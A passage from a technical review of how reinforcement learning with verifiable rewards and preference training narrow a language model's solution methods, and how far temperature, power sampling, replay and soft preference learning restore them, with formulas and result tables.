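Training can also make a whole problem unsolvable, which the feedback between correct methods does not explain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes this to a lack of correct samples. At a success rate of 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so give GRPO no training signal, while updates on other problems continue to change the model's weights. The rare correct answer can disappear before training has reinforced it often enough.

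Song and colleagues found evidence that training on some problems also affects how a model answers others it has not solved. During training, they counted the different final answers to problems the model had not yet answered correctly. If training on other problems had no effect, the model should keep answering these as the base model does. But its answers were less varied than those from the same number of base-model samples. Over the whole of training, the model also solved fewer of the training problems than the base model would have if sampled instead.

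Influence between problems must also have caused the locked problems in DeepScaleR. The 1,060 test problems did not overlap with its training data, so training never rewarded or penalised an answer to any of them. It must have strengthened some general tendency that helped on most problems and hurt on a few.

Yang offers a model of how this could make two equally hard problems diverge. Suppose training not only rewards correct answers but also makes all high-probability answers more dominant. One way to represent this is to square the probabilities and rescale them. Take two problems on which one correct answer has a probability of 0.1:

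| Wrong answers before training | Success rate after squaring |
|---|---|
| One answer with probability 0.9 | 1% |
| Ninety answers with probability 0.01 each | 53% |

The correct answer wins out over scattered wrong answers but not over a single tempting one. The repeated wrong results on locked problems fit this account. Results also became much more concentrated in the controlled runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After GRPO, the average number of different results per problem fell from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4, and the most common result's share rose from 51% to at least 83%. After supervised fine-tuning, the average number of different results was 8.6. Part of the decline under both methods reflects fewer wrong answers.

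Yang's findings also limit Zhou's explanation. In Zhou's simplified model, every problem below some success rate loses its correct answers, and every problem above it improves. But the two AIME problems had the same measured success rate, and one improved while the other got worse. A low success rate may increase the risk that a problem loses its correct answers, but it does not determine which problems do.

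### Preference training favours the majority even in theory

The ideal optimum of preference training behaves differently, because it does not value all good answers equally. Slocum and colleagues consider two answers on which people disagree. If a share s prefers the first, the standard reward model gives it an advantage of log(s / (1 − s)). Putting this advantage into the formula for π* multiplies the base model's odds between the two answers by

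(s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, if 80% of people prefer one answer to another, the optimal model's odds of giving the majority's answer are 4^10, or about a million, times the base model's. If the base model was equally likely to give either answer, the optimal model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, whereas a model that represented people's preferences would give it 80% of the time.

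β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, a model trained on even a 51/49 preference gives the more popular answer 98% of the time. Two synonyms that people like almost equally can therefore end up with very unequal probabilities.

The same effect can make a useful method rare. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem that needs coordinates, in a setting where 60% of preferred solutions to such problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If the model was equally likely to use either method before training, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would use coordinates 1.7% of the time, so a hundred attempts would probably still include at least one that does. At β = 0.01, the probability would be below one in 10^17. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, but ideal preference training, unlike ideal RLVR, does not preserve the ratios between the probabilities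 of good answers.

### Does every gain require a loss?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. In this model, training changes only how often the language model uses each strategy in a fixed set. If w_j is the probability of choosing strategy j, and q_xj is the probability that it solves problem x, the success rate on that problem is

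p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj

The probabilities w_j add up to 1, so using one strategy more means using another less. Liu assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. When the model uses a strategy less, the model's success rate must fall on the problems that only that strategy solves. Every increase in pass@1 therefore comes with a lower success rate on at least one problem.

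Suppose algebra is the only way to solve 70% of problems, geometry is the only way to solve the other 30%, and each method always works on its own problems. A model that uses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 0.50. If training makes the model use algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 0.66, but pass@10 falls from 0.999 to 0.895.

A trained model can do worse than its base model on some problem without the pass@k curves crossing. To show that they cross, Liu also assumes that only strategies with below-average overall success can solve the base model's hardest problems. Training then makes those strategies less common, so the base model must be ahead when k is large enough. If a generally successful strategy also works on the hardest problems, the curves need not cross.

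The assumption that each strategy has its own problems is stronger than saying that each is best at something. Liu gives an example with three strategies and three problems:

| Problem | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each strategy is best on one problem. But if a model shifts probability to C, taking 60% of it from A and 40% from B, its success rate stays the same on problem 1 and rises on the other two.

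The fixed set of strategies is an even stronger assumption. Under it, training cannot invent a strategy, combine two, or carry one out more reliably, because the values q_xj never change. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve, but this follows from ruling out new strategies. A model that learned to check its arithmetic could improve on both algebra and geometry. The theorem explains how a gain on some problems can cause losses on others, but does not show that real training has to work this way.

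Liu also proves that these losses depend on problems sharing strategies. If a model learned each problem separately and followed the exact gradient, no success rate would fall. This agrees with the evidence that training on some problems affects answers to others.

### Keeping rare solutions in training

As a remedy, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose continuing to train the model on methods that have become rare. Their replay method stores one correct example of each mode that the model finds, up to 16 per problem, and trains on these examples with equal weight, however often the model currently produces them. With MaxRL, an algorithm that gives more weight to rare successes, replay raised Qwen2.5-3B's average pass@8 by 15 percentage points and its diversity by 0.09. With Dr. GRPO, the gains were 28 points and 0.13.

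Weighting the examples equally accounted for much of the gain in diversity. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, eight answers to a problem covered an average of 0.32 more modes with equal weighting than with weighting by how often the model found each example, with no clear change in pass@8. The gains in accuracy probably came from replay's ability to keep training on stored answers when Dr. GRPO had nothing to learn from. On the Python task, 98.5% of the smallest model's Dr. GRPO groups were all correct or all wrong, and so provided no training signal.

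Replay also reduced losses on ordinary mathematics problems, where the verifier checks only the final result. These are the pass@32 scores:

| Benchmark | Initial model | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| AMC23 | 87.5% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 62.8% | 54.6% | 62.0% |

All correct solutions to a problem count as one mode here, so replay could not balance different ways of solving it. Replay helped by repeating solutions that the model might otherwise have lost. MaxRL without replay also reached 85.0% on AMC23, which suggests that giving rare successes more weight can be enough.

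Other remedies change which problems training uses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues give more weight to problems with few successes and skip those on which at least half of the sampled answers are correct. On OlympiadBench, this raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. GRPO achieved a higher pass@1 of 39.6%. Zhou instead keeps the model close to its base version on problems where the base model finds no correct answer in eight attempts, and reports better pass@1 and pass@256 than with GRPO across three runs.

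These results show that pass@1 can rise without lowering the total number of problems solved at large k, though some individual problems may still be lost. Replay can preserve only the methods that sampling finds. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B on MathIR, replay kept pass@8 at 74%, while training without it ended at zero, but nearly all the correct answers still used the same mode.

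## What raising the temperature can restore in principle

Raising the temperature can make methods that training has made rare more frequent, but it does the same for rare wrong answers. How much a rare method gains depends on how many rare wrong answers there are and on whether the temperature is applied to single tokens or to whole answers.

### Temperature on tokens and on whole answers

Ordinary temperature is token-level. Dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, separately at each position. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives what this does to a whole answer y:

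token-level: p(y)^(1/T) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_L)

Here p(y) is the answer's probability at T = 1, L is its length, and Z_t is the sum by which the sampler divides at position t. Sequence-level temperature applies the power to whole answers and divides only once:

sequence-level: p(y)^(1/T) / Z

where Z is the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible answers. Z is the same for every answer, so a more probable answer stays more probable at any temperature. The sums Z_t depend on the text so far, so token-level temperature can change the ranking.

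Suppose a model starts a solution with algebra 60% of the time and with geometry 40% of the time. Algebra then splits 70/30 into two versions, while geometry always continues in the same way:

| Answer | T = 1 | Token-level T = 2 | Sequence-level T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, version 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Algebra, version 2 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Geometry | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Token-level heating moves geometry from the second most likely answer to the most likely, because version 1 of the algebra solution loses probability at both choices, while geometry involves only the first. Sequence-level heating brings the probabilities of the three answers closer together but keeps their order.

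Token-level heating can even make a model's output less varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that sequence-level heating never lowers the entropy of the answers, and gives a two-token model in which token-level heating does. The drop in entropy is small in that example but can be large. Suppose a model refuses a request 10% of the time, with a fixed sentence, and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely answers. Token-level T = 2 turns the 9:1 odds against refusing into 3:1, so the model refuses 25% of the time. Sequence-level T = 2 cuts refusals to about 1%.

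Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that the difference between the two kinds of temperature in next-token probabilities depends only on how widely probability is spread over the continuations of each candidate token. They state the result for sharpening, but the algebra also holds for heating. If one token has N equally likely continuations and another has only one, sequence-level temperature multiplies the first token's odds by a further N^(1 − 1/T). In the refusal example this is √1000, or about 32, which turns odds of 3:1 into 95:1.

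Sequence-level temperature is rarely practical because Z is a sum over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^1000 texts of 1,000 tokens. Slocum and colleagues' method, soft preference learning, avoids the sum by building a sequence-level temperature into preference training. Sequence-level temperature is still the better starting point for working out what raising the temperature could restore, because its effect on a trained model follows from one line of algebra.

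### Why heating does not undo training

Ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales. Sequence-level heating turns the result into

trained model at temperature T ∝ base(y)^(1/T) × exp(r(y) / (βT))

Getting the base model back would require removing the second factor and leaving the first alone. Heating weakens both. At T = 2 it takes the square root of the reward's effect and also the square root of the base model's own preferences. The three-answer example from the previous section, with β = 0.2, shows the result:

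| Model | Method A | Method B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Ideal trained model, T = 1 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Ideal trained model, T = 2 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Ideal trained model, T = 10 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The wrong answer was the base model's most likely answer, and training made it the least likely. Sequence-level heating preserves the ranking, so the wrong answer stays least likely at every temperature, and no temperature restores the base model's distribution in the first row. Heating does make the rare method B more frequent than it was in either model at T = 1.

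The one exception is when the reward is the base model's own log-probability for the answer. Tomihari and Sato show that ideal training with this reward raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β. Sampling at a sequence-level temperature of 1 + 1/β, which is 6 when β = 0.2, undoes this exactly. But such training rewards an answer for being likely, whether or not it is right. A verifier rewards unlikely correct answers as much as likely ones, so RLVR changes the ranking of answers, which no temperature can reverse.

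### What else is in the tail

Now suppose that a trained model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.95 and by method B with probability 0.0001, and gives wrong answers the remaining 4.99% of the time. The effect of sequence-level T = 2 depends on whether the 4.99% belongs to one wrong answer or to 10,000 equally likely ones:

| Outcome | T = 1 | T = 2, one wrong answer | T = 2, 10,000 wrong answers |
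|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 95% | 81% | 4% |
| Method B | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Wrong | 5% | 18% | 96% |

With one wrong answer, method B becomes 83 times as frequent, and the number of attempts needed for an even chance of seeing it drops from about 6,900 to 84. With 10,000 wrong answers, method A nearly disappears, while method B becomes only about four times as frequent, and an even chance of seeing it still takes about 1,600 attempts.

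Before rescaling, n equally likely answers that share a total probability w have a combined weight of n^(1 − 1/T) × w^(1/T), which is √(nw) at T = 2. Dividing the same 4.99% among 10,000 answers instead of one therefore makes its weight 100 times as large. A lower temperature hardly helps, since even the best one for method B in the third column, about 1.5, raises its probability only to 0.055%. With more than about 200,000 wrong answers, T = 2 would make method B less likely than at T = 1.

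A model can also word the same method in many ways. If methods A and B also had 10,000 equally likely wordings each, all three weights would grow by the same factor of 100, and method B would again reach 0.8%. The effect of raising the temperature therefore depends on how much more widely the wrong answers are spread than the wordings of the rare method.

When temperature is applied to each token, the same problem arises at every position. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) used a strong model to estimate how many tokens are plausible at a given point in a text. In solutions to competitive programming problems, about 0.03% of the vocabulary accounts for 90% of the next-token probability, compared with about 4% in stories. The rest of the vocabulary is a long tail of unlikely tokens, and raising the temperature makes all of them more likely.

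In their theoretical analysis, raising the temperature helps at positions where the model gives some valid tokens too little probability, and hurts at positions where invalid tokens have a little probability. If half of the valid tokens at a position of the first kind evenly share 10% of the probability and the other half evenly share 90%, setting T = 2 raises the 10% to 25%. If 20 valid tokens at a position of the second kind evenly share 99% and 50,000 invalid tokens evenly share 1%, setting T = 2 raises the 1% to 83%. A long answer may need only a few choices of the first kind to reach a rare method, but it has to avoid invalid tokens at hundreds of positions of the second kind.

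Verine and colleagues tested this by training a model to write two two-digit numbers and their product modulo 97, a task with a known set of valid outputs. Half of the possible first digits were rare in the training data. As the temperature rose, the model's coverage of the valid outputs improved at first, then fell to zero. Truncation, such as top-p, can remove much of the tail of invalid tokens, but it may also remove the rare method's first token.

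### When heat raises the success rate

Jeong's comparison of scores, mentioned earlier as a reason why harder problems may prefer higher temperatures, has an exact form under sequence-level temperature. If an answer's score is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, and p is the success rate, then

d(ln p)/dT = (average score of all answers − average score of correct answers) / T²

where both averages are over answers sampled at the current temperature. Heat therefore raises the success rate only while correct answers score below the current average. Tomihari and Sato reach the same condition from the other direction: sharpening improves accuracy exactly when correctness and log-probability have a positive covariance.

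In the example with one wrong answer, nearly all correct answers use method A, and the average score of correct answers is −0.05. This is above the average of −0.20 over all answers, so raising the temperature lowers the success rate, from 95% at T = 1 to 82% at T = 2. The formula also works for any subset of answers. Method B scores −9.2, far below the average, so raising the temperature makes it more frequent even though the overall success rate falls, which is useful only to someone who specifically wants method B.

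The condition depends on the current temperature, so it can stop holding as the temperature rises. With 10,000 wrong answers, the average score is −0.66 at T = 1 and falls as the model gives improbable wrong answers more often. At about T = 1.5, the average reaches −9.2, the score of method B, and raising the temperature further makes method B rarer.

Token-level temperature has a similar condition, based on the difference between each chosen token's logit and the average logit at that position, summed over the answer. It is harder to apply because a correct solution may contain both tokens that become more likely as temperature rises and tokens that become less likely.

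Problems on which a model repeats one wrong answer, such as the olympiad problem described earlier, easily satisfy the sequence-level condition. The average score is close to that of the repeated wrong answer, so a correct answer is likely to score below the average, and raising the temperature should help. But the condition only shows whether a correct answer becomes more likely, not how many attempts it will take to get one.

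Suppose a model has only two possible answers, a wrong one with a probability of almost 1 and the correct one with a probability of 10^−12. At T = 2 the correct answer becomes a million times as likely, but its probability is still only one in a million, and an even chance of seeing it takes about 700,000 attempts. At T = 4 its probability rises to one in a thousand. But if there are also a million other wrong answers, each as unlikely as the correct one, raising the temperature makes them all equally more likely, and the correct answer's probability can't exceed one in a million at any temperature.

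### Sharpening a base model instead

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) lowered the temperature of a base model, the opposite of raising it in a trained one. They did this at the level of whole answers, without any training. Their target is the power distribution, in which an answer's probability is proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer y. This is sequence-level temperature with T = 1/α, and they mostly used α = 4, or T = 0.25.

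Low token-level temperature is not an adequate substitute for low sequence-level temperature. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model starts with A or B equally often. Two answers begin with A, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and two begin with B, with probabilities of 0.25 each. Token-level temperature cannot change the 50/50 first choice, so even at T = 0 a sampler that breaks ties at random misses the most probable answer half the time. Sampling at a sequence-level T of 0.5 chooses A 58% of the time, because A leads to the most probable answer. Karan and Du argue that sequence-level sampling helps reasoning because it avoids tokens that look likely but lead only to many improbable continuations.

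Sampling from the power distribution exactly would again require a sum over all texts. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which builds a Markov chain, a sequence of texts in which each depends only on the one before. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current text x and keep everything before it.
2. Let the base model rewrite the rest, which gives a candidate x′.
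3. Accept the candidate with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]), and otherwise keep x.

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of writing the candidate from the current text, and q(x | x′) is the probability of the reverse rewrite. These probabilities correct for the model proposing some texts more often than others. The unknown sum Z cancels because it divides both p(x′)^α and p(x)^α. If the base model writes candidates at T = 1 and α is 4, the acceptance ratio simplifies to (p(x′)/p(x))³, so a candidate half as probable as the current text has a 1/8 chance of acceptance. Karan and Du used low-temperature candidates instead, which worked better.

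After enough steps, the current text is effectively a sample from the power distribution. The algorithm builds the text in blocks of 192 tokens and takes ten steps after adding each block, to avoid starting from a poor complete answer. Karan and Du estimate that this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical MATH500 answer. The algorithm chooses between texts using only the base model's probabilities, without a verifier, so the final text counts as a single attempt.

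### Accuracy and pass@k against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models trained by GRPO on MATH problems. These are the single-attempt accuracies, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low token-level temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
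| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On mathematics, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. It was ahead on HumanEval, where GRPO's training on mathematics was less relevant. The 60-point lead for the Phi model is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO made that model worse at programming. The Phi model had also already been instruction-tuned, so it was not a true base model.

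A low token-level temperature achieves much of power sampling's gain without a Markov chain. On MATH500, it closed 67% of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. When Tomihari and Sato repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B test with four seeds, power sampling scored 71.4% and token-level T = 0.25 scored 68.3%, a gap of 3 points instead of 6. Choosing the low-temperature answer with the highest average log-probability per token from different seeds scored 75.6%. Picking the most likely of a few complete answers may therefore do as well as power sampling with less computation.

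On MATH500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k above 1. It also scored higher than ordinary sampling from the base model until the two scores met at large k. Karan and Du conclude that power sampling matches the accuracy of reinforcement learning without its loss of diversity.

An exact sampler would probably not preserve so much diversity. If a correct answer has a probability of 1% and a wrong one 30%, α = 4 raises the odds against the correct answer from 30:1 to 810,000:1, and pass@k on that problem falls sharply. The chain's short runs may prevent this, since separate runs can settle on different solutions before they reach the most probable one. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) describes how barriers between solutions hinder a sharply focused chain. It adds a second, flatter chain that explores more freely, and lets the two swap texts.

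Sharpening also helps only if more probable text is better. When Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a model with random weights, its answers became more probable but its accuracy stayed at zero. In open-ended writing, the most probable text can be poor. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 people rate sentences by GPT-2, and quality rose with probability only up to a point, beyond which the text was often repetitive. Their sequence-level sampler did badly against ordinary token-level methods even though it discarded the most probable texts. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, likewise found that versions of top-k and top-p that rescale probabilities once per text did worse in most settings than the usual versions, which rescale at each token.

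Karan and Du's results suggest that much of RLVR's gain in single-attempt accuracy could come from sharpening the base model's distribution. If RLVR only sharpened that distribution, sampling at the right sequence-level temperature would restore the base model, as in Tomihari and Sato's special case. But GRPO's answers were more concentrated than power sampling's on text to which the base model assigns high probability, and GRPO's pass@k was lower, so training had not produced the same distribution as power sampling.

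The Markov chain could also apply a higher temperature to a trained model's whole answers, with α = 0.5 for T = 2. If the model generated candidates at T = 1, the chain would accept every candidate less probable than the current answer, but would accept one 100 times as probable only 10% of the time. It would therefore move toward improbable answers, which include every improbable wrong answer as well as any rare correct method.

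## What happened when trained models were sampled at higher temperatures

Researchers have raised the sampling temperature of trained models to see whether they solve more problems or find more ways to solve the same one. Most of these experiments compare a model only with itself at a lower temperature, so a gain shows only that the higher temperature helps. To show that it brings back something training made rare, an experiment must also include the model from before training.

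### Matching the base model's entropy

In the most direct test, Yue and colleagues compared the reinforcement-trained Qwen2.5-7B with its base model on AMC23. At T = 0.6, the trained model's average entropy was 0.22 and the base model's was about 0.47. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy up to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the pass@k gap.

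Matching the entropies rules out one explanation of the crossover, that the trained model is less random overall at a shared temperature. But two models with the same average entropy can differ in where their randomness falls. Suppose two models write 100-token answers. One makes ten even choices between two good tokens and is certain of the other 90 tokens. The other has a 1.3% chance of writing a bad token at each step. Both have an average entropy of about 0.069 nats per token, but the first can write 1,024 different good answers, while 73% of the second model's answers contain at least one bad token. West and Potts encountered this limitation when they raised the temperature of trained models to match the base model's entropy and still got less uniform random numbers than the base model's.

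A temperature of 0.9 is also mild, because it is below 1 and so still makes rare tokens rarer than they are in the model's own distribution. Suppose a problem needs an unusual opening token that the trained model gives a probability of 1%, and the usual opening has the other 99%. The unusual opening's probability falls to 0.05% at T = 0.6 and 0.6% at T = 0.9. The main experiments also used a top-p threshold of 0.95. If this test did too, and the sampler applied temperature first, the unusual opening could not be sampled below about T = 1.56, because the usual opening alone would have a probability of at least 95%.

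In a separate temperature sweep, the base model's results worsened above T = 1 as its text became less coherent, while the trained model's results stayed fairly stable. Comparing the models at the same temperature above 1 would therefore put the base model at a disadvantage. The trained model could probably have been sampled well above T = 0.9 without breaking down, but its stable results give little sign that it would have solved many more problems at higher temperatures.

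### A Lean prover tested at one temperature

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, reports that additional attempts stopped solving new theorems, but this result does not test the effect of raising the temperature. The model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It proved 38 of 244 theorems within 16 attempts, 42 within 32 and still 42 within 64. The last 32 attempts at each of the 202 unproved theorems, 6,464 attempts in all, produced no proofs. An average success rate above about 0.05% on those theorems is therefore implausible at these settings, although the result comes from a single run.

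Burton infers that temperature sampling alone cannot move the model away from its usual methods. But every attempt used T = 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 0.95, and these settings can exclude a fairly common method. Suppose that, before these settings are applied, the model has a 90% chance of opening a proof one way and a 10% chance of opening it another way. T = 0.6 raises the first to 97.5%, so top-p discards the second. At T = 1 with the same threshold, the second opening would appear in one attempt out of ten.

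The model began its proofs of each theorem in very few ways. Burton looked at the first tactic, the command that begins a Lean proof, in up to 64 attempts per theorem. For 120 of the 244 theorems, the model always used the same first tactic, and the median number of different first tactics per theorem was two.

Forcing the model to start differently worked better than sampling again. Burton added a different opening tactic or a short hint to the prompt for each attempt, and the model proved 55 theorems within 16 attempts and 60 within 64. Over three runs, the average gain at 16 attempts was 12.3 theorems. Rewording the instructions did not increase the number of theorems proved, and adding irrelevant comments reduced it from 38 to 25. So the model could complete proofs from openings that it seldom or never chose.

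It is less clear that training removed the ability to find these proofs, because the base model proved no theorems with or without the suggested openings. With the same openings, Goedel-Prover, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, proved an average of 10 fewer theorems over three runs.

### More solution modes from hosted models

d'Aliberti and colleagues did vary the temperature. They switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and sampled eight answers to each of 480 ModeBench problems, whose verifier tells different correct solutions apart. The last column below divides the number of modes by the share of problems solved:

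| Temperature | Correct answers | pass@8 | Modes per problem | Modes per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 62.1% | 65.6% | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| T = 0.5 | 61.2% | 72.3% | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| T = 1 | 59.1% | 75.2% | 0.96 | 1.28 |
| T = 1.5 | 57.7% | 79.8% | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| T = 2 | 55.9% | 79.4% | 1.15 | 1.44 |

From T = 0 to T = 2, pass@8 rose by 13.8 percentage points and the number of modes per problem rose by 0.47, while accuracy fell by 6.2 points. Both gains are far larger than the sampling error. But T = 0 is a weak baseline, because eight greedy answers are nearly identical. From T = 1 to T = 1.5, pass@8 rose by 4.2 points, or about 20 problems, with no further gain by T = 2.

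Raising the temperature therefore helped a model that had probably gone through several kinds of training to solve more problems and find more distinct solutions per solved problem. Even at T = 2, however, eight answers to a solved problem contained fewer than 1.5 distinct solutions on average.

Reasoning made a larger difference than temperature. On the same 480 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol with medium reasoning had a pass@8 of 98.1% and found 1.62 modes per problem. Much of the increase in modes comes from having more correct answers to count, but turning on reasoning is still a better way to get several correct solutions than raising the temperature.

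Two other hosted models gained nothing clear when d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 on 120 problems:

| Model | Correct answers | Modes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 98.6% → 96.4% | 1.61 → 1.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.6% → 21.3% | 1.93 → 0.98 |

Grok's gain of 0.05 modes is well within the margin of error. At T = 1.5, 696 of Kimi's 960 answers reached the token limit before finishing, compared with none at T = 1.0. About 77% of the 264 answers that finished were correct. A higher token limit might therefore have let Kimi finish more answers correctly, but only if they were still coherent when they were cut off.

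All three services accepted a requested temperature, in GPT-5.6 Sol's case with reasoning off, which some other current models do not.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also compared heat with their replay method, which keeps training a model on every solution mode it has found. They took four correct answers from a model and then withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, to see whether any of the four still worked. For the models trained without replay, they tried eleven combinations of temperature, top-p and number of samples, and picked the best one for each kind of task. Replay still did better on all five kinds, by 1.4 to 37 percentage points. Since the ordinary models had the advantage of choosing their best setting after the fact, this is good evidence that the settings tried could not replace replay.

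### Soft preference learning

Slocum and colleagues compared two ways of making the outputs of preference-trained models more varied. One was to raise the token-level temperature of a model trained with DPO. The other was their own method, soft preference learning, which trains the model towards a higher sequence-level temperature.

The method splits the KL penalty into two parts. The KL divergence from the base model equals a cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model writes text that the base model would rarely write, minus the trained model's own entropy. Ordinary preference training gives both parts the same weight, β. Soft preference learning gives entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

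average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

In the ideal case, an answer that would have probability p(y) under DPO gets a probability proportional to p(y)^(β/α). This is a sequence-level temperature of α/β, so α = β gives ordinary DPO.

In the earlier example, 80% of people prefer one answer to another and the base model is equally likely to give either. The ideal odds in favour of the majority's answer are 4^(1/α). Slocum and colleagues used β = 0.1, so ordinary DPO gives odds of about a million to one. A sequence-level temperature of 2 means α = 0.2 and reduces the odds to 1,024 to one, so the minority's answer still has a probability of only 0.1%. The odds match people's preferences, at four to one, only at a temperature of 10, where α = 1. A user can't change α after training, so each new temperature requires training another model.

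### Stories, chat and opinions

Slocum and colleagues first asked for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model often gave the doctor the same name. At T = 1.4, its stories varied more but contained many non-words, and one published example turns into fragments of computer code. Soft preference learning at a temperature of 2 also increased variety and damaged the text much less, although one of its published stories is hard to follow.

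For chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with both soft preference learning and DPO, and 16 answers were sampled for each of 500 prompts. Three measures of quality were each plotted against three measures of variety. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at higher temperatures in all nine comparisons. When DPO could also use min-p, top-p or top-k to remove unlikely tokens, soft preference learning beat every alternative in only six. Much of its advantage over simply raising the temperature therefore comes from avoiding bad tokens, which truncation does without retraining.

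Broken text can also raise measured variety. In a test on 60 political statements, DPO at temperature 1.4 and soft preference learning at temperature 2 had a similar spread of opinions on the median statement. One of the published DPO answers turns into scraps of code and foreign words, but the judge model still scored it as strong agreement. Some of the apparent spread may have come from scores like this one.

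### Best of 128 on mathematics

The mathematics experiment is closer to the question of lost solutions. Besides the heated DPO models described earlier, it included models trained with soft preference learning. The table gives pass@128 in percent, with problems grouped by difficulty:

| Method | GSM8K, hard | MATH, hard | GSM8K, medium | MATH, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, T = 1 | 48.8 | 28.0 | 85.3 | 69.1 |
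| DPO, T = 1.1 | 54.1 | 30.6 | 80.2 | 62.7 |
| DPO, T = 1.2 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| Soft preference learning, 1.1 | 58.3 | 29.2 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| Soft preference learning, 1.2 | 43.1 | 31.9 | 74.4 | 67.0 |

On the hard GSM8K problems, soft preference learning scored about 10 points higher than ordinary DPO and 4 points higher than the best result from DPO sampled at a higher temperature. It needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128. On the hard MATH problems, its largest lead over higher-temperature DPO was about 1 point.

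These leads depend on the temperature chosen and rest on few problems. A temperature of 1.1 did best on hard GSM8K problems but trailed heated DPO on hard MATH problems. A temperature of 1.2 did best on hard MATH problems but scored below ordinary DPO on hard GSM8K problems. A user who had to choose one setting in advance could therefore have done worse than without raising the temperature. Slocum and colleagues sampled 200 problems from each dataset, so a lead of 4 points within one difficulty group is at most nine problems. When they added min-p to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and soft preference learning did best on the hard MATH problems.

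On the medium problems, ordinary DPO beat both settings of soft preference learning, even with 128 attempts. On hard GSM8K problems, DPO at T = 1.1 and soft preference learning at 1.1 had the same single-attempt accuracy, 1.24%, but differed by 4 points at k = 128. Since they were equal at k = 1, the later gap must come either from soft preference learning spreading its successes more evenly across problems or from sampling noise.

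All of these results compare preference-trained models with one another. The mathematics experiment did not measure pass@128 before preference training, so it cannot show whether DPO had made the extra problems harder to solve.

### A game player that heat hardly changes

Supervised fine-tuning produced the clearest case of a model that resists heat. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. The training examples showed one best move for each position, even when several were equally good. They then sampled the original and fine-tuned models, without reasoning, at three temperatures, and measured how much the entropy of their play increased:

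| Change in temperature | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | +0.73 | +0.09 |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | +0.48 | +0.06 |

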